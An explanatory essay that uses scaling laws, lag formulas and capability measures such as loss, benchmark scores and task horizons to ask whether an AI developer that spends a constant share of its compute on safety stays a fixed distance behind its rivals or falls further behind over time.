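# Does a constant share of compute spent on safety leave an AI developer a fixed distance behind, or further behind each year?

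## The question and the ideas it needs

Companies that build large AI models have limited computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, names three uses for it: serving customers, developing stronger models, and doing research that makes models less likely to cause harm. All three run on the same chips. The field calls this resource compute, meaning the amount of calculation used to train, test or run a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single sum or product of two numbers.

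Suppose two AI developers start with the same amount of compute, equally able staff and the same methods, and add chips at the same rate. They also spend equal amounts of compute on customers. The careful developer spends a share s of the remainder on safety, while its rival spends nothing on safety. The careful developer's capability compute, which is what it has left for making models more capable, is (1 − s) times that remainder. If s is 0.2 and each developer has 100 units to divide, the careful developer has 80 units of capability compute and its rival has 100. Some years later, when each has 1,000 units to divide, the figures are 800 and 1,000. The shortfall has grown from 20 units to 200, but the ratio is still 0.8. Does the careful developer stay a fixed distance behind, or does it fall further behind each year?

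A fifth is within the range that people in the field have proposed. As Gan recounts, OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute to aligning superintelligent AI in 2023, and Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's own estimate for one week of 2026 was about 6% of research compute. OpenAI's pledge covered only the compute it had secured by then, so the promised amount would have become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. With a constant share, the amount of compute spent on safety grows as long as the total does.

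In Gan's model, a developer can take the fifth of its compute that it spends on safety from either capability research or customer service. If it takes the compute from customer service, customers get less service, but every new capability still arrives on its original date. The two-developer comparison assumes that the compute comes from capability research, which is the harder case for the careful developer.

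### The alignment tax

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the alignment tax, or safety tax, as the amount by which an aligned AI system costs more to build than an unaligned one. Roughly, an aligned system tries to do what people want it to do. The cost can be money, developer time, extra compute or worse performance. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the other extreme, aligning a system would make it useless, so a developer would have to choose between an unaligned system and none.

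Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, in which he credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The talk was published the next year as Christiano (2020), *Current work in AI alignment*. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax: persuade developers to accept it, individually or by agreement with each other, or do research that reduces it.

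Yudkowsky had already made a similar comparison of two developers in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017, now on the Alignment Forum). He imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar compute. One cuts every possible corner, while the other hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25%. He proposed that the careful project would need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. He supported this mostly with analogies, such as NASA software that cost 100 times the usual amount per line because it had to be almost free of bugs. Under the 50% figure, the careful project falls further behind the longer the work lasts, while the two-year figure is a fixed delay.

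Jan Leike, who led the safety team at OpenAI, later divided the alignment tax into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work itself, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. The fifth of its compute that the careful developer spends on safety is a development tax in Leike's terms, but it also leaves the developer with a weaker model than its rival's. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a way to express such taxes in one unit. The method fixes a level of safety, measures how much capability the model loses in reaching it, and converts that loss into an equivalent amount of training compute. The result is a compute-equivalent penalty. If a safety measure weakens a model as much as losing 5% of its training compute would,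 the penalty is 5%, even if the measure itself uses hardly any compute.

### Two views of what competition does

A company can take precautions and remain near the frontier if the distance between the two developers stays small and fixed. If the distance grows each year, even a precaution that uses little compute could eventually put careful developers far behind the frontier and leave the most capable systems to those who took no precautions.

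Leike leaned towards the pessimistic view where markets are competitive. He thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive there, because customers who use a model through a programming interface can easily switch suppliers. He gave the example of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though he added that the products differed in other ways. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a similar argument when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, saying that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause, and quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral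 commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

These companies have a commercial interest in not slowing down, so their testimony calls for some caution. A pause also differs from a steady safety share. During a pause, capability compute falls to zero, so the gap must grow for as long as the pause lasts. That doesn't show what happens to a developer that keeps working with 80% of its rival's compute. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models partial restraint. Each company gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. When one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down too, but by less, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule binding all of them. This result concerns total risk, not how far behind the restrained company ends up.

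Optimists think the tax is small or that customers will accept it. Leike himself pointed out that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, which the company had trained to follow instructions, to untuned models of similar size. For them the tax was negative, at least before counting the content restrictions that came with it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds synthetic text to a developer's existing data, with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models the demand side, with one company supplying a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The businesses bear the cost when the chatbot gives bad advice, and competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profits. The supplier may still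 spend too little, because it does not collect the full benefit. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors of this kind but not catastrophes, which are what the pessimists mostly have in mind.

Neither side, then, has shown what happens to the distance over time. To calculate that, we first need to know how compute turns into capability.

### Loss and the power law

To train a language model, a developer runs it over a large body of text and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers so that it predicts each next piece of text better. Loss is the model's average error at this task, so lower is better. The error on each piece is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next, with the sign reversed. A probability of one half scores 0.69, a quarter scores 1.39, and complete certainty scores 0. Some writers therefore call loss log-perplexity. No model can get the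 average down to zero, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The part of the loss above the lowest achievable average is called the reducible loss, and compute can shrink only that part.

It shrinks according to a power law: each doubling of compute multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor. Suppose that the factor is 0.9 and that the reducible loss starts at 1.00. One doubling brings it to 0.90, a second to 0.81 and a third to 0.73. Every step takes off a tenth of what remains, but every step also costs twice as much as the one before. Halving the reducible loss takes between six and seven doublings, or about 96 times the original compute. The example is close to life. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, put the figure at roughly 90 times for a well-known published fit. As a formula,

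reducible loss = A × C^(−α),

where C is compute, A is a constant that sets the scale and α is the scaling exponent. A factor of 0.9 per doubling corresponds to an α of about 0.15.

A logarithm is the number of times you multiply 1 by a fixed base to reach a given number. In base 2 it is the number of doublings, so the logarithm of 8 is 3. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios become equal distances. The gap between 80 units of compute and 100 is about a third of a doubling, and so is the gap between 800 and 1,000. The careful developer's shortfall therefore grows tenfold in units, from 20 to 200, but stays the same in doublings.

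An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. In a power law, the elasticity is the exponent, so with α at 0.15, 1% more compute lowers the reducible loss by about 0.15%. Economists also apply elasticities to the pace of research. Gan assumes that this pace has an elasticity of one half with respect to research compute. Because that is below one, a cut in compute reduces the pace by a smaller percentage, and a developer that halves its research compute keeps 71% of its former pace.

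### A gap in level and a gap in growth rate

The answer depends on the difference between starting with less and growing more slowly, which savings accounts can illustrate. Account A starts with $1,000 and earns 5% a year. Account B also earns 5% but starts with $800, which is 20% less. Account C starts with $1,000 but earns only 4%.

| Year | A: $1,000 at 5% | B: $800 at 5% | C: $1,000 at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
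| 0 | $1,000 | $800 | $1,000 |
| 10 | $1,629 | $1,303 | $1,480 |
| 25 | $3,386 | $2,709 | $2,666 |
| 50 | $11,467 | $9,174 | $7,107 |

B has a gap in level. It holds 80% of A's balance every year and reaches each of A's balances, whether $2,000 or $10,000, about 4.6 years late. C has a gap in growth rate, so its share of A's balance keeps falling, from 91% in year 10 to 62% in year 50. Its delay also lengthens: C reaches A's year-10 balance 2.4 years late and A's year-50 balance 12 years late. Yet C holds more than B for over two decades, so someone who saw only the first few years of figures could easily misjudge which account would end up further behind.

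The interest rate affects how far B runs behind A, even when both accounts earn the same rate. At 10% instead of 5%, B would run only 2.3 years behind, because a fixed shortfall takes less time to make up when everything grows faster. Growth also shortens the delay in Gan's model of AI development. A developer reaches a fixed endpoint in 18 months if it puts half of its compute into capability research and in 22.1 months if it puts in a quarter, a delay of 4.1 months. With no growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months.

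The careful developer described so far is like account B. It has a fifth less capability compute than its rival, and the compute of both grows at the same rate. Fogelson and colleagues study frontier companies that spend more on compute every year and smaller developers whose spending stays flat and who gain only from better chips and methods. That pair is more like accounts A and C, so the results do not apply directly to a developer that gives up a constant share. They would become relevant if spending on safety also slowed the careful developer's growth, for example because the compute it gave up would have produced better algorithms, or because a weaker model earns less money for new chips.

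The claim that the careful developer belongs with account B, and will stay there, depends on three assumptions. One is that loss is the right measure of capability. Fogelson and colleagues show that the gap between the same two developers can close on some measures, such as loss, and persist or grow on others.

Another is that safety takes a constant share of compute. Leike thought that most of the cost of aligning InstructGPT did not depend on the size of the model, which would make the share fall as models grow. He also expected that the techniques of the time would eventually stop working on more capable models, and their replacements could raise the share.

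The last assumption is that a developer's compute budget does not depend on its past success. Gan takes the growth of compute as given and lists this as a limitation of the model. Fogelson and colleagues note that spending on compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it. If customers pay less for the careful developer's weaker model, the developer will have less to spend on the next round of chips. The compute it has left after safety work, which started 20% smaller, will then also grow more slowly.

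## How a steady compute penalty passes through a power law

A model's total loss is its reducible loss plus the floor that no amount of compute removes:

L(C) = L₀ + A × C^(−α).

Here C is the compute a developer spends on training the model, L₀ is the floor, and A and α are the scale and the scaling exponent, as before. The careful developer trains with (1 − s)C instead of C. How much worse its model is depends on α. Published estimates of α range from about 0.05 to 0.18.

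### Where the exponents come from

The oldest estimate of the exponent is also the lowest. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained a wide range of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Loss fell as a power of model size, amount of text and compute. The exponent for compute was about 0.050, or 0.057 in another fit. Their formula had no floor, although they noted that the curve must flatten before loss reaches zero.

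Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor in. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They then fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the floor, the second term is the error that comes from the model's limited size, and the third is the error that comes from limited training. Their fit put E at 1.69, a at 0.339 and b at 0.285.

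To get a single exponent for compute from this formula, we need to know how a developer should divide compute between a larger model and more text. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so C = 6ND, and with C fixed, a larger N means a smaller D. As compute grows, the division that minimizes loss shrinks both error terms by the same factor. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) shows that substituting this division into the formula leaves a power law in compute alone, with α = ab/(a + b), which is 0.155 for the values above.

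To test their advice on how to divide compute, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. It beat Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and had used the same compute on much less text. But their fit had an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart, refitted the curve and got different values. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and its confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. The refit raises the floor to 1.82 and α to 0.178.

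That still leaves a threefold difference from Kaplan's exponent. Pearce and Song attribute most of it to Kaplan's small models, the missing floor, and leaving out embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary and make up a large part of a small model. They generated artificial results from the Chinchilla formula, analysed them in Kaplan's way, and got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069, close to Kaplan's 0.057. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the two studies' conflicting advice on model size to Kaplan's training schedules, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar explanation. In Pearce and Song's experiments, the schedule mattered much less than how parameters were counted, though their models had fewer than five million parameters.

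For reducible loss, 0.155 to 0.178 is therefore the better range, and 0.05 is useful mainly as a low extreme. All these exponents are for models trained to reach the lowest loss for their training budget. Many developers now train smaller models on far more text than would minimize loss for that budget, because small models are cheaper to run. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, tested this practice on 104 models and found that it changes A but leaves the exponent about the same. It therefore doesn't change the ratio between our two developers if both do it to the same degree.

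### A constant ratio and a shrinking difference

We can now work out the gap. Suppose that both developers have the same A, α and L₀, which is reasonable if they use the same methods and data. Suppose also that a safety share of 20% makes the careful developer's largest training run 20% smaller, along with the rest of its capability work. Then

rival's reducible loss = A × C^(−α),

careful developer's reducible loss = A × ((1 − s)C)^(−α) = (1 − s)^(−α) × A × C^(−α).

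The second is the first multiplied by (1 − s)^(−α). That factor does not contain C, so the ratio between the two is the same however much compute they have. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference in loss:

difference = ((1 − s)^(−α) − 1) × A × C^(−α).

This does contain C, and it falls as compute grows, in proportion to the rival's own reducible loss.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a version of the Chinchilla formula, L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7. With s at 0.2, the factor is 0.8^(−0.155), or about 1.035, so the careful developer always has 3.5% more reducible loss than its rival.

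| Rival's training compute (FLOP) | Rival's reducible loss | Careful developer's reducible loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.2913 | 0.3016 | 0.0103 |
| 10^25 | 0.1427 | 0.1477 | 0.0050 |
| 10^27 | 0.0699 | 0.0723 | 0.0025 |
| 10^29 | 0.0342 | 0.0354 | 0.0012 |

The difference roughly halves each time compute grows a hundredfold. A developer that spends half of its compute on safety has about 11% more reducible loss than its rival. At 10^25 FLOP, that is a difference of 0.016, which also roughly halves with each hundredfold increase in compute.

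The exponent affects the size of the ratio, but the ratio stays constant as compute grows. A safety share of 20% means 4.1% more reducible loss with the refitted α of 0.178, and only 1.1% more with Kaplan's α of 0.05. The 1.1% is less reassuring than it looks because Kaplan's formula has no floor, so the percentage applies to the whole loss. By that formula, the difference would be about 0.017 at 10^25 FLOP and 0.013 at 10^27, so it would shrink much more slowly than with the refitted α.

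These are long extrapolations, since 10^27 FLOP is some 1,700 times the roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP used to train Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that their results curve slightly on logarithmic axes, where a pure power law would give a straight line. If α drifts as compute grows, the ratio will drift too, but slowly. Even a change in α from 0.155 to 0.178 moves the ratio by only half a percentage point.

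### The delay in time

The careful developer's delay depends only on its safety share and how fast its compute grows. The developer reaches its rival's present loss when its capability compute has grown to what its rival has now. With a safety share of 20%, that requires growth of 25%, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The delay is the time that 25% growth takes.

Better algorithms shorten this time, since they let a developer reach the same loss with less compute. Effective compute is compute multiplied by such gains. If the effective compute of both developers grows G-fold each year, the careful developer catches up with its rival's present position after a time lag τ for which (1 − s) × G^τ = 1. Taking logarithms gives

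τ = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln G,

where ln is the natural logarithm and τ is in years. Neither A, α nor L₀ appears in it. The formula holds for any curve on which more effective compute always means lower loss, provided that both developers are on the same curve and get new algorithms at the same time.

| Safety share | Lag at 14-fold yearly growth | Lag at 5-fold | Lag at 1.4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 9 days | 14 days | 2 months |
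| 20% | 31 days | 51 days | 8 months |
| One third | 56 days | 92 days | 14 months |
| 50% | 96 days | 157 days | 25 months |

The 6% row corresponds to Anthropic's estimate of its own safety spending for one week of 2026, and the one-third row to the minimum that Bengio and colleagues called for. The three growth rates come from Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate that training compute grows 5-fold a year and that algorithms improve 2.8-fold, which multiply to 14-fold. The 1.4-fold rate is the yearly growth in computation per dollar. A developer would grow at that rate if its budget stayed flat and its algorithms stopped improving.

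As with the savings accounts, the lag stays constant while growth is steady and lengthens if growth slows. If yearly growth fell from 14-fold to 1.4-fold, a one-month lag would eventually grow to eight months. The difference in loss would still shrink, but more slowly.

A shrinking difference in loss is therefore weak evidence that a developer is keeping up. Gundlach and colleagues study an unequal pair like the one in Fogelson and colleagues' work: a developer with a fixed budget of $1,000, and a leader that starts with the same budget but increases it about 3.6-fold each year. By the formula above, the difference in loss grows for a little over three years and shrinks from then on. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that models with small budgets will approach the performance of the best. Measured in time, however, the small developer falls further and further behind. Better chips and algorithms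 raise its effective compute 3.9-fold a year, while the leader's grows 14-fold, so in year 10 it has what the leader had early in year 5. Its lag grows by nearly six months each year. The difference in loss also shrinks for a developer that spends a constant share of compute on safety, but that developer's lag does not grow.

### How fast effective compute is growing

The 5-fold estimate for training compute covers 2010 to 2022. For algorithms, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites the research group Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year. The post's own guess is somewhat less than threefold a year for loss in the two or three years before it was published, and 4.5-fold for algorithmic progress of all kinds, including gains that do not lower loss. The lag is similar across these figures. If training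 compute still grows 5-fold a year, a safety share of 20% gives a lag of 30 days with a threefold gain from algorithms and 26 days with a 4.5-fold gain.

More recent evidence suggests that growth has been far from steady. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Pachocki proposed that developers use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the latest models below 0.8 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the record (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

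Under a power law, loss should fall more slowly each year if effective compute grows at a steady rate. An acceleration therefore suggests that effective compute began to grow much faster, or that the curve itself changed. We can estimate the growth rate, ln G, by dividing the yearly fall in loss by α times the reducible loss. But nobody knows the reducible loss for OpenAI's code, because nobody knows the floor. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the measure's weaknesses.

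Suppose the floor is 0.5 and α is 0.155, as for general text. If the loss was roughly 0.9 in the slow period and 0.8 in the fast one, effective compute grew about 1.4-fold a year before February 2026 and about 29-fold a year after it. With a safety share of 20%, the lag would have dropped from more than seven months to 24 days. With a floor of 0.3, it would have dropped from 11 months to 40 days. These figures are rough, but with either floor the lag shrinks from several months to a few weeks.

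It isn't clear how long the fast period will last. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and expects progress to keep accelerating. It also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The blog's writer doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits using a small sample. *gw's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused compute. If so, the fast period is partly catching up, and the lag should lengthen again once OpenAI has caught up.

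OpenAI's chart cannot settle the matter because it plots loss against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall came from compute and how much from better methods. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss a good predictor of how strong a model will be after this first stage of training. But loss leaves out what the model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning, where it learns to solve problems and write code. A company whose loss stood still for years could therefore have kept improving its products, and the gap can look different on other measures of capability.

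### Reading the curve in reverse

At 10^25 FLOP, the careful developer's loss is 0.0050 higher than the rival's loss of 1.84, a difference of about 0.3%. The careful developer would need 25% more training compute to remove that difference, so someone who saw only the two losses might underestimate how much the safety work had set it back.

When the exponent is low, even a small reduction in loss takes much more compute. With an α of 0.05, the compute required rises as the 20th power of the factor by which the loss falls. Cutting the loss by a tenth would take about eight times the compute, and halving it would take about a million times. In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described similarly poor returns on a more practical measure. Raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about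 65% to 75%. A billion-dollar model would reach only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar model 90%. These figures cover improvement through scale alone, and developers had already beaten them by using existing models more inventively.

The careful developer's penalty is stated in compute, so it already includes the large amount of compute needed to lower loss. Adding that compute to the penalty would count it twice. The developer gave up a fifth of its compute, and to catch up it would need 25% more than it has left, which is the same amount.

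The lag grows if a safety measure adds a fixed amount to a model's loss. For example, filtering training data for safety might raise loss by 0.0050 at every scale. At 10^25 FLOP, that would be equivalent to losing 20% of the developer's compute. The equivalent rises to 36% at 10^27 FLOP and 59% at 10^29, because 0.0050 is a larger part of the reducible loss that remains. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the lag would go from one month to two in about 21 months, and to four in another 21. The filtering also raises the lowest loss the developer can reach, so once a rival's loss falls below that level, no amount of compute would let the developer match it.

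## Which measures of capability make the gap shrink, hold or grow

Whether the careful developer's gap shrinks, holds or grows depends on how the chosen measure of capability changes with the logarithm of compute. Loss is one such measure, but a customer may care more about how long a job the model can finish, and a buyer choosing between two models may care only about which is better.

### The slope rule

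Let x be the natural logarithm of effective compute and P(x) the capability a developer reaches with it, on any measure. The careful developer has (1 − s) times its rival's effective compute. On the logarithmic scale it is therefore a fixed distance behind, ln(1/(1 − s)), which is 0.223 for a safety share of 20% and 0.693 for one of 50%. So

gap = P(x) − P(x − ln(1/(1 − s))) ≈ slope × ln(1/(1 − s)),

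where the slope is the rise in P when x goes up by one, which means that compute has grown about 2.7-fold. The approximation is close as long as the slope changes little over that distance.

A constant safety share keeps the developer a fixed distance behind in log compute, so the capability gap changes only if the slope of the capability measure against log compute changes. If the measure flattens as compute grows, the gap shrinks toward zero. If it rises in a straight line, the gap stays fixed, and if it rises ever more steeply, the gap widens. Loss flattens as compute grows, so the gap in loss shrinks. At 10^25 FLOP, the slope of loss is 0.155 × 0.1427, or 0.022. Multiplying this by the log-compute gap of 0.223 gives a loss gap of 0.0049, close to the exact value of 0.0050.

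Researchers can also calculate the gap from the time lag and get the same answer. Under steady growth, the careful developer now has the capability its rival had one lag ago, so the gap on any measure is whatever the rival has gained since then. With a safety share of 20% and 14-fold yearly growth, that is 31 days of progress. This method is useful when researchers know how fast a measure rises each year but not how it depends on compute.

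### Measures with a ceiling

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, usually scored from 0 to 100%. Scores tend to follow an S-curve in log compute, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. On a logistic curve, the most common S-curve, the slope is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. The gap in scores is therefore largest when the rival scores 50%. A 2-point gap there shrinks to 0.7 points when the rival reaches 90% and to less than 0.1 at 99%.

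Gundlach and colleagues fitted an S-curve to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They found that the better-funded developer's advantage lasts longer on jobs that need several correct answers. The same is true when the gap comes from a constant safety share. If a job needs five correct answers, the gap peaks when the rival gets each answer right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a single answer. On a test where perfect scores are possible, the peak is also about a third higher than for single answers. So the gap can still be growing on longer jobs after it has started to shrink on short questions.

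Gundlach and colleagues also interpret a shrinking gap in loss by asking how much text an ideal observer needs to tell which of two models predicts better. For a 5% chance of error, the number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. That comes to about 530 tokens for the careful developer and its rival at 10^25 FLOP, 1,080 at 10^27 and 2,200 at 10^29. The two models become harder to tell apart on ordinary text, even though the careful developer is still 31 days behind.

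In the group's own comparison of a fixed $1,000 budget with one that grows 3.6-fold a year, the gap in loss peaks after

ln(ln 14 / ln 3.9) / (α × ln 3.6) years,

where 14 and 3.9 are the yearly growth factors of the two developers' effective compute. That is 3.3 years with an α of 0.155 and roughly a decade with Kaplan's lower exponent of 0.057. The initial rise happens because the ratio between the two budgets keeps growing. The careful developer's ratio to its rival is constant, so its gap in loss falls from the start.

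Gundlach and colleagues compared their prediction with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens quickly converged on the best models overall. The group had expected this, because the price of running a given model falls about ninefold a year even on a low estimate. The evidence on training budgets was inconclusive. The group lacked figures on training compute, so they used parameter counts, which are public only for open models. By that measure, the gap looked constant or even growing. The gap in scores was also largest in 2023–24, whereas their model of training predicted a peak around 2027. Two models that keep improving on a test with a maximum score must eventually converge, so these scores are weak evidence about work without a ceiling.

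### Measures that rise in a straight line

Engineers often count reliability in "nines", so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Fogelson and colleagues connect this count to loss. Suppose a task takes T tokens and a single wrong one ruins it. If the model gets each token right with probability e^(−L), where L is the reducible loss, it completes the task with probability e^(−LT). When failures are rare, the failure rate is about L × T. Since L falls as a power of compute, the failure rate does too, and the number of nines rises linearly with log compute.

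With an α of 0.155, a developer that spends 20% of its compute on safety is 0.015 nines behind its rival at every scale, which means it fails about 3.5% more often. When the rival fails 1,000 times in a million attempts, the careful developer fails 1,035 times, and when the rival fails 10 times, the careful developer fails 10.35 times. The difference therefore shrinks from 35 failures to 0.35 as both developers improve.

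The total harm from those extra failures could still grow. Fogelson and colleagues argue that misaligned behaviour may do more harm each time as models become more capable. At 14-fold yearly growth in effective compute, the failure rate falls by about a third each year. If the damage per failure rises by more than about 50% a year, the careful developer's extra failures do more total damage every year, even though there are fewer of them.

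A capability index is meant to avoid the ceilings of single tests. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so adding a harder test can extend the scale upwards. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that ability measured this way rises roughly linearly with log compute. If so, a developer that spends a constant share of its compute on safety would stay a constant number of points behind.

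On a scale where GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150 points, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described this record as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The increase is about 19 points a year, so a lag of 31 days is equivalent to about 1.6 points. This figure is only illustrative, because it compares two companies' models and Epoch has since changed its statistical method, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

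Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress has sped up on three of the four measures it examined, including the index. Progress was two to three times as fast among reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

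How far behind the careful developer falls depends on why capabilities are accelerating. If each doubling of effective compute now adds twice as many index points, the same safety share puts the developer twice as many points behind, but the lag in time stays the same. If effective compute is doubling twice as often, the gap in points stays the same and the lag halves. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied the cause at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was doing some of the research. That would mean effective compute was growing faster, which would shorten the lag. But outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,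 according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Task horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed measuring capability in units of human time. A model's 50% task horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time skilled people take. To estimate it, METR runs the model on a large set of software tasks, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon has no obvious ceiling, since tasks can always be longer.

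Whitfill, Snodin and Becker argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) that a model's time horizon is a power law in effective compute. They tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models within a family use the same methods but different amounts of compute. A single slope of about 0.454 fitted both families well. For most of these models, they estimated the horizon from benchmark scores rather than measuring it directly.

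If the exponent is 0.454, a 20% safety share multiplies the horizon by 0.8^0.454, or 0.904, at every scale. The careful developer's horizon is then about 10% shorter than its rival's, and the gap in hours grows as horizons lengthen. The gap is about 6 minutes when the rival's horizon is one hour, nearly 4 hours when it is a working week of 40 hours, and 193 hours, or almost five weeks of work, when it is a working year of 2,000 hours.

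A simple model of long tasks shows where this growth comes from. Suppose a task has n steps, each with an independent probability of error, and one error ruins the whole task. The chance of success is (1 − error)^n. Setting this equal to a target q and solving for n gives

n = ln(q) / ln(1 − error) ≈ −ln(q) / error.

A model with a 1% error rate per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one with a 0.01% error rate has the same chance at about 6,900 steps. If the careful developer's model makes 3.5% more errors per step, as in the calculation for nines, it falls short by 2 steps in the first case and by more than 230 in the second. As Fogelson and colleagues point out, a shrinking error rate and a growing horizon can therefore describe the same progress. This calculation gives the right form of growth but too small an exponent. If errors fell only as fast as loss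 does, the exponent for the horizon would be about 0.155, a third of what Whitfill and colleagues found.

The true exponent for today's best models could be higher still. METR (2026) calculated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a later update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. An exponent of 0.454 and 14-fold yearly growth in effective compute imply a doubling every seven months, which fits the older trend. Fitting the new trend requires either effective compute growing about 160-fold a year or an exponent near 0.88. With the higher exponent, a 20% safety share would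 shorten the horizon by 18%.

Some evidence points the other way. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, the line flattened a little at the largest models, and a curve that levels off fitted slightly better. If that curve continued indefinitely, the horizon would approach a maximum and even the gap in hours would eventually close. But the curve rests on 30 data points from older models, and the measured horizon has since grown faster.

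Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem with treating equal ratios as equal gaps. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. While two developers' models are in that easier range, a small difference in compute could produce a large ratio between their horizons, which would narrow again once both were past it.

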